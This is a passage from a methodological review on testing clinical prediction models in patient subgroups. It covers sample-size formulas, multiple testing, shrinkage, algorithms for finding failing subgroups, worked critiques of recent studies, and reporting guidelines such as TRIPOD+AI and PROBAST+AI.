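where A = C(1 − C)/(SE² × φ(1 − φ)) and δ = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C). An interval 0.1 wide requires an SE of about 0.0255. With an expected C-statistic of 0.7 and events in 10% of patients, N is 1,154. With a C-statistic of 0.8 and events in only 1.8%, it is 4,252.

These calculations treat the validation population as one group. Riley and colleagues also want performance reported with confidence intervals in key subgroups, so researchers have to repeat the calculation with each subgroup's own event rate and expected C-statistic. With a C-statistic of 0.75 and an event rate of 10%, a subgroup needs 1,008 patients. If it makes up 4% of the population, as patients over 75 with cardiovascular disease did in the arthritis example, the whole study needs about 25,000. A subgroup in which the model ranks patients poorly needs more, with 1,355 patients required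 at a C-statistic of 0.60. Researchers can use *powerROC* (2025), a web tool, to plan sample sizes for testing discrimination.

### Testing many subgroups

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm, on average, in one of every 20 subgroups where nothing is wrong. If researchers test 20 such subgroups and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real subgroups overlap (many patients over 75 also have heart failure), so the percentage will differ, but the expected number of false alarms is still one.

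Chance is easy to overlook when only the worst subgroup result is picked out. Suppose a model's true C-statistic is 0.75 in all 20 subgroups, each with 20 events and 180 non-events. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.63 and the highest about 0.87. If a paper reported only these two, the model would appear to work well in one subgroup and fail in another.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a difference is significant only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if chance were the only cause) is below 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose the true C-statistic is 0.65 in a subgroup with 20 events and 180 non-events, and 0.80 elsewhere. An uncorrected test would detect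 the failure about 58% of the time, and a corrected one about 19%.

Naming the subgroups in advance costs much less. A researcher with a clinical reason to worry about three groups needs to correct for three tests instead of 20. Advance naming also fixes the boundaries. Someone who tries age cut-offs of 70, 72, 75 and 80 and reports the most striking has run four tests, even if the paper mentions one. Without a list written beforehand, readers cannot count the tests. (Algorithms that search through thousands of subgroups need corrections of their own.)

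### Overlapping intervals and missing differences

Two subgroups can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, is not a test of the difference. If both estimates have the same standard error s, their intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference is significant at the 5% level once the estimates are 2.77s apart. Intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

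*Development and validation of a cardiometabolic multimorbidity prediction model* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates a Chinese adult's five-year risk of having at least two of five conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. The model's AUC was 0.765 (0.728 to 0.802) in people aged 60 or under and 0.705 (0.660 to 0.750) in older people. The intervals overlap, but the DeLong test, a standard test for comparing AUCs, gave a p-value of 0.046.

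That is weak evidence by itself, especially because Li and colleagues also compared a second pair of subgroups. The decline with age in QRISK3 and CShock makes it more believable.

Li and colleagues make the opposite mistake in their second comparison. The AUC was 0.737 in people with none of the five conditions at the start and 0.699 in people with one. The p-value for the difference was 0.301, and they describe the performance as "statistically comparable". But the confidence interval for the difference, calculated from their figures, runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, so the model's ranking might be slightly more accurate in people with one condition than in people with none, or much less accurate.

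To show that a model performs similarly in two groups, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the limit is a difference of 0.05 in the C-statistic, the C-statistic is 0.75 and 10% of patients have events, each group would need about 2,000 patients and 200 events, even if the two estimates were identical.

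### Three published tables

Acute mesenteric ischaemia is a sudden loss of blood supply to the intestine. In *Predictive factors for mortality in acute mesenteric ischemia*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 235 patients, 44 of whom died in hospital. Its AUC was 0.849 overall. In patients with heart failure, a very sick group, the AUC was 0.939 (interval 0.831 to 1.000), which looks unusually good.

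The table of patient characteristics shows that only 17 patients had heart failure, of whom 11 died and 6 survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 66 pairs, and the model ranked 62 of them correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.939. One more survivor with a higher predicted risk than all 11 who died would have lowered the AUC to 0.805. The specificity of 100% in this group is based on only six survivors, and its confidence interval extends down to 54%.

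None of the study's five subgroup comparisons was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that discrimination was consistent across groups. In the comparison by age, however, the interval for the AUC in patients under 65 ran from 0.543 to 1.000. Discrimination in that group could therefore be anything from nearly useless to perfect, so the result cannot support a claim of consistency. The model was also trained on the patients in these subgroups, which probably makes all the AUCs too high.

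Trigeminal neuralgia causes attacks of severe facial pain, and surgeons can treat it by moving a blood vessel away from the nerve. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective study*, used brain scans to predict whether this operation would succeed. They report "robust performance across different age groups", with an AUC of 0.841 in 46 patients under 65 and 0.853 in 54 patients aged 65 or over.

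Surgery succeeded in 91.3% of the younger patients and 94.4% of the older ones, which implies four failures in the younger group and three in the older. Each failure in the older group accounts for a third of the pairs of one failure and one success. The published intervals, 0.714 to 0.942 and 0.728 to 0.953, look too narrow. Newcombe's formula gives a lower limit near 0.63 and an upper limit above 1 in both groups, which suggests that there are too few failures even for this formula to work well.

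The researchers call these analyses exploratory and mention the small number of failures, which makes the word "robust" hard to justify. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its tally of correct and incorrect predictions includes 16 failed operations, but only 6 of the 99 patients in the analysis had one.

PRISM uses a medical language model to answer 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether they will die within a week. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports its AUC for two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups. The intervals overlap in 20 of the 21 pairwise comparisons within these categories. The exception is ages 40 to 54 compared with 85 or over. As the paper notes, overlap is not a formal test.

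| Age | Patients | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,028 | 0.928 | 0.887–0.948 |
| 40–54 | 1,073 | 0.924 | 0.905–0.936 |
| 55–69 | 1,938 | 0.897 | 0.875–0.914 |
| 70–84 | 1,598 | 0.887 | 0.860–0.906 |
| 85 or over | 719 | 0.868 | 0.825–0.892 |

The intervals for ages 40 to 54 and 70 to 84 barely overlap, and a rough test from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. That would be significant if this were the only contrast, but a Bonferroni correction for 21 contrasts requires 0.0024. Pairwise contrasts also miss that the AUC falls at every step from the youngest band to the oldest. Five equally precise estimates that differed only by chance would come out in that exact order one time in 120. A single test for a trend with age, planned in advance, would be better than ten pairwise contrasts.

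Hispanic and Latino patients had the lowest AUC in the table, 0.822, with an interval from 0.774 to 0.923. The group had 18,786 predictions but only 511 patients. Predictions about the same patient are not independent, so Shafiq and colleagues rightly resampled patients to calculate the intervals. They say this interval contains the estimates for all other ethnic groups, although the AUC for Black patients, 0.929, is just above it. Their decision to draw no conclusion and to investigate the group before the system is used still seems right, because the data are too weak to establish a failure and a true drop of 0.10 would be too large to ignore.

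### Borrowing information from other patients

When a subgroup is small and more data are unavailable, researchers can use data from patients outside it to make the estimate of the model's performance more stable. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, note that a validation study of a few thousand Americans might include only a few dozen Black men aged 39 to 52. Data from White men of that age and from younger Black men may help show how the prediction model performs in this group.

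Their method uses a second model, the evaluation model, which describes the scores that the prediction model gives to different kinds of patients. It works as follows:

1. Choose an evaluation model. In a simple version, scores follow a normal curve whose mean depends on the patient's outcome, subgroup and other characteristics.
2. Fit it to all patients together. Miller and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which produces many plausible sets of parameters instead of one.
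3. Check how well it predicts the scores of patients left out of the fitting. Compare it with a smoothed histogram of scores from the subgroup alone. If the histogram does better, revise the evaluation model or return to the ordinary estimate.
4. Simulate many scores from the fitted model, and calculate the subgroup's AUC from them.
5. Repeat the process on bootstrap samples to obtain a confidence interval. To save time, reweight the parameter sets from step 2 instead of refitting the model for each sample.

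The gain comes from having less to estimate in each subgroup. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in patients with and without the outcome, and the two means are d apart, the AUC is Φ(d/(σ√2)). An evaluation model can estimate σ using thousands of patients, and d partly from similar groups.

Miller and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated population of five million, so they knew the true AUC in each subgroup. They based the population's characteristics on an American health survey. They drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people and tried six kinds of prediction score. For every kind, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate results on average than using each subgroup's data alone. Accuracy improved most in the smallest subgroups.

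Miller and colleagues also used 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The prediction model estimated whether a patient would be readmitted, and they treated its results on the full dataset as the truth. In samples of 5,000, the new method always gave narrower intervals than the ordinary one, and its estimates were often closer to the true AUC. But its intervals were slightly too narrow, so they missed the truth more often than they should. The study tested only the AUC and two measures that depend on a threshold, so the results do not show that the method works for calibration.

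The choice of evaluation model matters a lot. The simplest model added up separate effects of age, sex, ethnicity and outcome. This makes d the same in every subgroup, and the AUC nearly the same too. The model did well when the simulated scores had a simple structure. When the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, its AUC estimates were much worse than the ordinary ones, even in some large subgroups. The check in step 3 detected this problem.

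The more flexible evaluation models let d vary with age, sex and ethnicity, but only through pairs of terms, such as age with outcome. A failure confined to older women of one ethnic group would need a term for the whole combination. Without it, the evaluation model would estimate d for these women from the general patterns for older people, women and that ethnic group, which would hide the failure. A small subgroup may have too few patients for the check in step 3 to reveal this.

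### Shrinkage of subgroup estimates

One of the flexible models also used hierarchical shrinkage, which pulls uncertain subgroup effects towards a common value. Researchers can apply the same idea directly to a table of C-statistics. They assume that the true values in different subgroups vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and estimate both from the table. If a subgroup's own estimate is C with standard error s, its shrunken estimate is

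C* = wC + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose μ is 0.80 and τ is 0.04, and two subgroups both have an estimate of 0.65. One has 20 events and 180 non-events, so s is 0.07, w is 0.25 and the shrunken estimate is 0.76. The other has ten times as many patients, so s is 0.022, w is 0.77 and the estimate rises only to 0.68. The method therefore treats most of the drop as chance in the small subgroup but as real in the large one.

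If the assumptions hold, shrinkage reduces the average error across subgroups, because extreme estimates from small groups are usually partly due to chance. But if the model's true C-statistic in the small group is 0.65, the shrunken estimate is 0.11 too high, the same kind of error as in van Klaveren and colleagues' simulated hospitals.

Shrinkage is most likely to hide a true outlier when the group is small and most other groups are alike. The similarity of the other groups makes τ small, which pulls all estimates more strongly towards the average. Shrinkage can also hide an outlier when a table has only four or five subgroups, because the estimate of τ is then very imprecise and may be zero, which gives every group the same estimate.

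Shrinking a subgroup's estimate towards the average of similar groups can help. If performance declines with age, for example, the estimate for patients over 85 should move towards the value predicted by the trend, not the average for all ages. Researchers should publish the original estimates beside the shrunken ones so that readers can see which small groups' estimates changed most. A group that still causes concern can then be tested alone in new patients, where its result is no longer biased by its selection as the most extreme.

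## How can failing subgroups be found when nobody has named them in advance?

A model can be well calibrated in every age group and for every illness, yet fail in patients who combine a certain age with a certain illness. An invented test of 10,000 patients shows how:

| Group | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | E/O ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75, kidney disease | 400 | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
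| Over 75, no kidney disease | 1,600 | 240 | 200 | 1.20 |
| 75 or under, kidney disease | 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 1.50 |
| 75 or under, no kidney disease | 7,000 | 350 | 390 | 0.90 |

The model predicts as many events as occur both in patients over 75 (320) and in patients with kidney disease (200). Checking age and kidney disease separately would therefore give an E/O ratio of 1.00 each time, even though the model predicts a third too few events in patients over 75 with kidney disease. Training makes this pattern more likely, because it tends to match expected and observed totals for single characteristics but not for their combinations.

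Checking every combination of patient characteristics soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define 40 groups when taken singly, 760 in pairs and 9,120 in threes. Even for a faultless model, testing all 9,120 three-characteristic groups at the 5% level would produce about 456 false positives, and many of the groups would contain very few patients. Several algorithms are designed to find the failing groups without testing them all.

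### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson call their algorithm the unfairness tree, but by "unfair" they mean only a difference in performance. The algorithm splits patients into two groups, then splits each of those, and so on. Each split uses the characteristic for which there is the strongest evidence that calibration varies.

For a characteristic such as age, the algorithm compares two shares at every possible cut-off: the share of all observed events that occurred in patients at or below that age, and the share of all expected events that the model placed there. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

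T = max over z of | Σ Yᵢ·1[Zᵢ ≤ z] / Σ Yᵢ − Σ pᵢ·1[Zᵢ ≤ z] / Σ pᵢ |

Yᵢ is patient i's outcome, pᵢ is their predicted risk and Zᵢ is their age. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose patients aged 75 or under account for 70% of expected events but only 55% of observed ones. The model then places too little of the total risk in patients over 75, and T is 0.15 if no other age cutoff gives a larger gap. To allow for treatment, Neher and Wolfson replace Yᵢ with the estimated untreated outcome they use for the counterfactual discrepancy.

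The tree then grows as follows:

1. Calculate T for every characteristic.
2. Keep each patient's outcome and predicted risk together as a pair, but reassign the pairs at random among the patients, and recalculate T. Do this 500 times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which T is at least as large as in the real data.
3. Pick the characteristic with the smallest p-value, provided it is below 0.05 divided by the number of characteristics. If none qualifies, stop.
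4. Try each cut-off for that characteristic and split the patients where T is largest.
5. Repeat the process within both new groups, to a maximum depth of five splits.

The groups at the ends of the branches are called leaves. Choosing the characteristic before the cut-off prevents a bias towards continuous measurements. Weight, for example, has hundreds of possible cut-offs, so it has many more chances than a yes-or-no characteristic to produce a large gap by luck.

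T cannot detect an error that is proportionally the same for everyone, because each share is a proportion of its own total. If a model underestimates everyone's risk by 10%, the two shares still agree and the tree finds nothing, so researchers also need to check the overall E/O ratio.

Neher and Wolfson tested the tree on simulated patients with ten characteristics, two of which caused the prediction errors. With 1,000 patients, the tree made a false split in 4.8% of 500 datasets when the model had no errors, close to the intended 5%. It split in 94% when the errors were large, with predicted odds about 1.65 times too high in patients with both characteristics. It split in 36% when the errors were half that size on the log-odds scale, and in 11% when they were a quarter of the size. Larger samples improved detection.

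When the errors were large, the tree used at least one of the two responsible characteristics in 92% of datasets but recovered their combination in only 29%. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to find combinations, probably due in part to testing one characteristic at a time. In the invented table above, T is zero for age group and for kidney disease. A tree given only those two characteristics would never make the first split, so it could not reach the failing group.

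### Six models of death after a heart attack

GUSTO-I was a trial of clot-dissolving drugs that enrolled heart attack patients in 15 countries between 1990 and 1993. Neher and Wolfson used data on the 30,510 patients who received streptokinase or tPA. They trained six models to predict death within 30 days on 20% of these patients, grew the trees on 60% and checked the results on the remaining 20%.

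The simplest of the six models used only age and Killip class, a four-level grade of heart failure after a heart attack. The most complex were a random forest and two regressions that allowed curved effects for predictors such as age. All six performed similarly overall, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82 and generally good calibration.

The trees nevertheless found groups in which predicted and observed risks differed, most of them defined by three or more characteristics. Age, sex, systolic blood pressure and Killip class recurred across the models. The two models based on age and Killip class had the most extreme errors, as one would expect of models that leave out so many predictors.

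Failing groups can be large. One of the detailed regressions underestimated risk in 5,013 patients from outside the United States whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease and who had no history of cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk in 5,993 American patients without severe heart failure whose heart attacks had not affected certain parts of the heart. The two groups made up about 60% of the patients used to grow the tree.

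In the held-out patients, each leaf's error correlated strongly with the original estimate. Small leaves were less reliable, and Neher and Wolfson found that leaving out those with fewer than 50 patients was a practical compromise. This cutoff filters the results and is not a stopping rule for the tree. It is lenient, because if 7% of patients die, chance alone will produce one to seven deaths in 95% of leaves of 50 patients, or observed risks from 2% to 14%.

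The correction for multiple tests also covers only the characteristics compared at a single split, not the whole tree, so Neher and Wolfson describe the leaf estimates as exploratory.

### Trees for other performance measures

A search for calibration errors can miss subgroups in which the model ranks patients poorly by risk. In one simulation from the GUSTO-I paper, inflated predictions for patients without the event made the AUC about 15% lower in the worst-affected group than in unaffected patients. With 1,000 patients, the tree split the patients in only 63% of datasets, so it found no subgroup in the rest.

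Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, developed trees that can search on any measure that gives one number per group, including the AUC. For every possible split, the algorithm calculates

s = (M₁ − M₂)² / Var(M₁ − M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the model's performance in the two resulting groups, and chooses the split with the largest s. If the AUC is 0.80 on one side (standard error 0.02) and 0.72 on the other (0.03), s is 4.9. The algorithm first grows a tree that is too large, then prunes it, using cross-validation to check which splits hold up in patients left out. By default, a split has to contribute more than 4 to be worth keeping, which corresponds to a difference of two standard errors.

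The version of the algorithm that can handle the AUC rarely finds subgroups that don't exist, but it also tends to miss real ones. In simulations with 1,000 patients, using squared error as the measure, it correctly made no split in 97.8% of runs when performance was the same for all patients. When a faulty model created four groups with different accuracy, this version recovered all four in only 3.2% of runs, and two alternative versions did so in 4.3% and 7.4%.

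Another of these simulations used a correct model and made the outcome noisier in one group. The tree identified that group in 95.7% of runs, as Zhang and colleagues designed it to do, but no model could have predicted those patients' outcomes better without new information. A search on squared error or the AUC finds patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, whether or not the model is at fault. *SubROC* (2025), which describes another AUC-based search, reports that a group's size and its proportion of events also influence which groups look exceptional.

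Zhang and colleagues applied their algorithm to PLCOm2012, a model that estimates six-year risk of lung cancer, using data on 48,909 participants in an American screening trial. They limited the tree to three levels of splits, with at least 500 people in each leaf. Because cross-validation divides people at random, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 random seeds. In 70% of these runs the tree made no split, leaving everyone in a single group, with an AUC of 0.68 in the test data.

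Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AUC does not vary substantially between subgroups. That may be right, but the algorithm often missed real groups in the simulations, and a search on the AUC does not assess calibration. The remaining 30% of runs used the same people and the same model, so a different random division was enough to produce a subgroup.

Averaging many trees reduces this instability. In each of another 1,000 simulations, forests and boosted trees (sequences in which each tree corrects the previous ones) estimated the model's error more accurately than a single tree did. However, they give an estimate for each patient instead of a group that a doctor could recognise.

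### Performance among similar patients

The localized AUC also gives each patient a separate estimate. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, calculate it from all patients but give more weight to those who resemble patient i:

LAUC(i) = Σ wᵢₖwᵢₗ·1[pₖ > pₗ] / Σ wᵢₖwᵢₗ

The sums run over all pairs of a patient k with the event and a patient l without it, and ties count half. The weight wᵢₖ is (1 − dᵢₖ)¹⁵, where dᵢₖ is the average difference between patients i and k across all characteristics and ranges from 0 for identical patients to 1. A patient at a distance of 0.1 has a weight of 0.21, and one at 0.3 has a weight of 0.005. If all weights were equal, the result would be the ordinary AUC.

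Ren and colleagues say the method avoids the loss of statistical power from dividing patients into subgroups. This seems too strong, since dissimilar patients contribute almost nothing to a patient's estimate. If few similar patients had the event, the estimate will still be imprecise.

They tested PREVENT, an American cardiovascular risk model, on 17,748 participants in NHANES, a US health survey. Using 70% of the data, they trained a second model to predict the localized AUC from participants' characteristics. They then split the other 30% in half by predicted value. PREVENT's ordinary AUC was 0.88 in the half with higher predicted values. For the lower half, the paper gives both 0.78 and 0.73, but only 0.73 falls within the reported confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77.

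The pattern held in 355,122 UK Biobank participants, with an AUC of 0.761 in the high group and 0.708 in the low group. The gap shrank to 0.05, but finding it in the same direction in another country is good evidence that the division is not just chance. Both tests counted only cardiovascular deaths, whereas PREVENT also predicts non-fatal events.

It is less clear whether a flaw in PREVENT causes the gap. Older people, men, smokers and people taking blood pressure drugs were more likely to be in the low group, so a narrow case mix could explain much of the difference. In one of Ren and colleagues' simulations, a single process generated everyone's outcomes, yet the method still split people into halves with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.88. The half with the lower AUC consisted of people with middling risks, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict.

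Ren and colleagues therefore recommend checking how widely the predicted risks are spread in the low group, and comparing the group's actual AUC with the AUC expected if every predicted risk were correct (the model-based concordance).

### Starting from the worst-predicted patients

AFISP first collects the patients for whom a model performs worst and then looks for a description of them, which is the reverse of how a tree works. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. The data came from 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network, with 91 characteristics available for defining groups.

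1. From the chosen characteristics, estimate how large the model's error is likely to be for each patient.
2. Take the worst 5% of patients, the worst 10% and so on, and calculate the AUC in each subset. Here it was 0.986 in all patients and 0.919 in the worst 5%.
3. Select the largest subset with an AUC below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.944, this was roughly the worst 10%.
4. Train a set of short rules, such as "sepsis and anaemia", to distinguish this subset from the other patients.
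5. Keep the rules whose groups have an AUC significantly below the minimum, after correction for multiple tests, and a large enough difference in error.

This produced 13 groups, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.93. The AUC was lowest in a group of 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the groups combined two characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have found those exact groups. The list was repetitive, with eight of the 13 groups involving nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure.

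SliceFinder, an existing algorithm, searches more thoroughly than AFISP. It checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two characteristics and flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP had found. When Subbaswamy and colleagues planted a failing group in simulated data, SliceFinder found it in about 95% of 50 runs and AFISP in about 83%. But AFISP was much faster when there were many characteristics, and its 13 groups are easier for clinicians to review than 748 overlapping ones.

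The minimum AUC of 0.944 is a questionable standard because it was a simpler model's AUC in the whole population. Patients with sepsis have a narrower case mix, so even a model that predicts their risks correctly might have an AUC below 0.944 among them.

A follow-up test gives better evidence of a correctable fault. Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more patients from the worst group while keeping the number of other patients fixed. The AUC in that group rose, which suggests that a shortage of training examples was part of the problem.

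Failing subgroups are harder to find in medical images, because the relevant characteristic may not be in the records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They grouped 22,281 test images by the model's predictions and by visual features that a second model extracted. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 resulting groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded characteristics such as age.

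The worst group was distinguished mainly by the model having predicted an enlarged heart, so its sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 2% are almost automatic and reveal less than they appear to. Its AUC of 0.67 is stronger evidence of a problem. Other groups had no clear explanation. Two had the same description, support devices such as tubes plus something unknown, and sensitivities of 39% and 15%. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that experts examine such cases.

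### Groups on which models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same patient different risks, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If one model ranks the patients in a subgroup much better than the other, the worse one has room for improvement there. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, turns this into a score:

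V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS

D is the difference between the two models' AUCs in the subgroup, divided by 0.30, and S is 1 − exp(−3π), where π is the subgroup's death rate. With an AUC difference of 0.10 and a death rate of 10%, V is 0.19. To be high priority, a subgroup must have a V significantly above 0.25 and an AUC difference significantly above 0.05.

Adu Bonsu compared a random forest with a logistic regression for predicting death in hospital among intensive care patients. The method ranked 158 subgroups specified beforehand, including many combinations of two or three characteristics, rather than searching freely. The random forest had an overall AUC of 0.802 and the regression 0.753, a difference of 0.049, which exceeds the study's own limit of 0.02 for comparable models. Some of the disagreement between the models therefore just reflects the regression's worse overall performance.

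Nine subgroups had clear AUC differences, and eight of the nine involved a cardiac diagnosis. The highest score, 0.31, was in cardiac patients aged 80 or over, but there were only 581 of them. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 158 subgroups qualified as high priority. Sample size was a major obstacle. Adu Bonsu calculated that 75% of the subgroups defined by one characteristic had enough patients, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

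Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. Each model underestimated mortality in the tenth of cardiac patients it ranked at highest risk. The random forest predicted 45% mortality when the observed rate was 54%, and the regression predicted 25% when it was 40%. The results also depend heavily on which models are compared. When Adu Bonsu compared five models instead of two, the number of subgroups with an AUC difference above the 0.05 floor rose from 9 to 67.

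### Confirming a discovered group

The worst group found by a search usually looks worse than it is, because it was selected for looking bad. The effect grows with the number of groups searched. If an algorithm considers 1,000 separate groups of 100 patients, and the model correctly predicts an average risk of 20% in every one, the "worst" group will typically have an observed risk of about 33%. In new patients of the same kind, the observed risk would be about 20%. The same selection also exaggerates the size of real failures.

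Zhang and colleagues describe a solution in which researchers find the groups in one part of the data and measure performance in another. The second estimate is free of selection bias because those patients were not used to choose the groups. However, splitting the data makes the estimate less precise and the search less likely to find a real failure. If researchers use half the patients for each task, the standard error in a group is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all of them.

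Using held-out patients corrects the estimate but does not make the group's boundaries stable. If a tree's first split changes from age to blood pressure, every later group changes too. Subgroup rankings can be just as unstable. In Adu Bonsu's study, the ranking of subgroups by V in one part of the data had a correlation of only 0.03 with their ranking by AUC difference in another.

One check is to repeat the whole search on bootstrap samples and count how often each patient falls in a failing group. Comparing patients is more informative than comparing definitions, because "over 80" and "over 75 with heart failure" may cover many of the same people. As a related safeguard, AFISP keeps only rules that recur across the trees of a random forest, but the threshold in the Johns Hopkins study was low, at 2.2% of the trees.

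Once researchers have fixed a group's definition, they can test the group in new patients as if they had named it in advance. Patients from another hospital or country provide a stronger test than a random part of the same dataset. PREVENT's low group passed such a test in UK Biobank, while Subbaswamy and colleagues had no data from outside their hospital network.

Clinicians then have to judge what the definition means. Enrolment in the United States helped to define both of the large GUSTO-I groups, but nationality is unlikely to affect survival directly. Enrolment there may reflect differences in treatment or in which patients joined the trial, and those could have changed since 1993. The time chest pain took to ease also raises a practical problem, because a doctor who needs a risk estimate when the patient arrives may not know it yet.

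## What does reporting a subgroup failure achieve?

Once researchers have confirmed that a model fails in a subgroup, they should at least tell the people who use it. Reporting the failure does not change the model's intercept or weights, so every patient gets the same predicted risk as before. But it can change who uses the model, which patients they use it on and how far they trust the result. A hospital may choose another model, a guideline committee may exclude the subgroup, and a doctor may treat a predicted risk of 8% as a minimum.

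The benefit therefore depends entirely on what people do with the information. In the earlier invented group of 1,000 patients over 75, the model's net benefit was 50 per 1,000, compared with 56 for treating everybody. Suppose the developers publish this result and advise doctors to offer treatment to everyone over 75. If all doctors follow the advice, they will treat another 65 future cases and 535 patients who would have stayed well, and the net benefit will rise by 6. If only a third of them follow it, the gain will be about 2. Recalibrating the model would have added 22, because it would have kept the model's ranking of these patients, which is still partly accurate and which the advice discards.

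### What a usable report contains

Riley and colleagues argue that users need to know how inaccurate a model could be and in which patients, and whether recalibration or some other change would help. A sentence such as "performance was lower in older patients" tells them almost none of this. For the invented model, a short but usable report might look like this:

| | All patients | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|
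| Patients | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Events | 420 | 150 |
| C-statistic (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) | 0.68 (0.63–0.73) |
| E/O ratio (95% interval) | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) | 0.63 (0.55–0.73) |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 0.95 (0.68–1.22) |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 46% | 57% |
| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 92% | 63% |
| Net benefit per 1,000, using the model | 11 | 50 |
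| Net benefit per 1,000, treating everybody | −64 | 56 |

A few sentences should accompany the numbers:

> The study protocol listed patients over 75 as one of three subgroups to test. In this group, the model predicts 63 events for every 100 that occur. Doctors should not use a predicted risk below 10% as a reason to withhold treatment from a patient over 75. The error is similar at all levels of predicted risk, so recalibration may correct it.

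Leaving out part of this could mislead a reader. For example, sensitivity is higher in the older group than in all patients, so a report that gave only sensitivity would make the model seem to work better in the group where it fails.

The advice must depend on how the model failed. If it had ranked patients over 75 poorly but predicted the right number of events, doctors could still use its predictions as a reasonable guide to the group's average risk. However, they would have little reason to treat a patient with a predicted risk of 14% differently from one at 11%.

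### What the guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. Its checklist of 27 main items replaces a 2015 version. About 200 researchers, clinicians, editors and others rated the draft items in the second survey round.

Item 23a covers performance estimates with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". Other items supply much of what a reader needs to interpret those estimates:

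- the number of participants and events in each analysis
- differences between key demographic groups in their characteristics, treatments and missing data
- whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups
- any recalibration for particular groups, with the updated model and its performance
- where to find the study protocol, or a statement that none exists

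Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers decide which subgroups are "key", and the item's only example is sociodemographic. The guideline's definition of fairness also mentions age, ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status, but not illness. A paper could report results by age and sex but not for patients with several chronic illnesses, and still appear to comply.

The separate checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals but does not mention subgroups, so a doctor who reads only the abstract may not learn of a failure. No item explicitly covers which patients the model is unsuitable for, although authors could state this under the items on limitations and applicability.

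TRIPOD+AI covers how openly researchers describe a study, while its companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), helps readers judge how far to trust it. *PROBAST+AI* has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Assessors use the answers to rate the quality of the development, the risk of bias in the test results and the model's applicability to their own purpose.

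Moons and colleagues say that the tool addresses fairness throughout, but none of its 34 questions is solely about performance in subgroups. Several cover likely causes of failure, such as unrepresentative data, or predictors and outcomes that were defined or measured differently for different participants. But a study that reported only overall results could still get favourable answers to all the questions as worded.

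The applicability ratings are more useful here, because they depend on the patients the assessor has in mind. A committee writing guidance for people with diabetes can name them as its target population, then rate a model as a poor match for that purpose even if the original study was sound.

Following either document is voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires it. Moons and colleagues suggest that journals should recommend or require PROBAST+AI and that regulators should use it to review medical software based on prediction models.

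### Missing and selective results

Many validation studies have not reported calibration even for their patients as a whole. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 external validation studies published in 2010, of which 68% did not report any check of calibration. Only 11 included a calibration plot, and 46% had fewer than 100 events in total. Without a calibration check, a study could not have revealed a subgroup whose predicted risks were too high or too low, so at most about a third of these studies could have done so.

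Those studies predate both versions of TRIPOD, and current practice may be better. But the gap has not disappeared. Selder and colleagues' 2026 study has no calibration results for any of its seven subgroups.

Reporting cannot make a model overfit, because it does not re-estimate any weights. But selective reporting can mislead readers. Suppose ten teams each test a model in a subgroup where its true C-statistic is 0.70, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.05. If only the teams that get a result above 0.70 publish, the published average will be about 0.74. Readers would then overestimate the model's performance, even if every paper reported its own data accurately.

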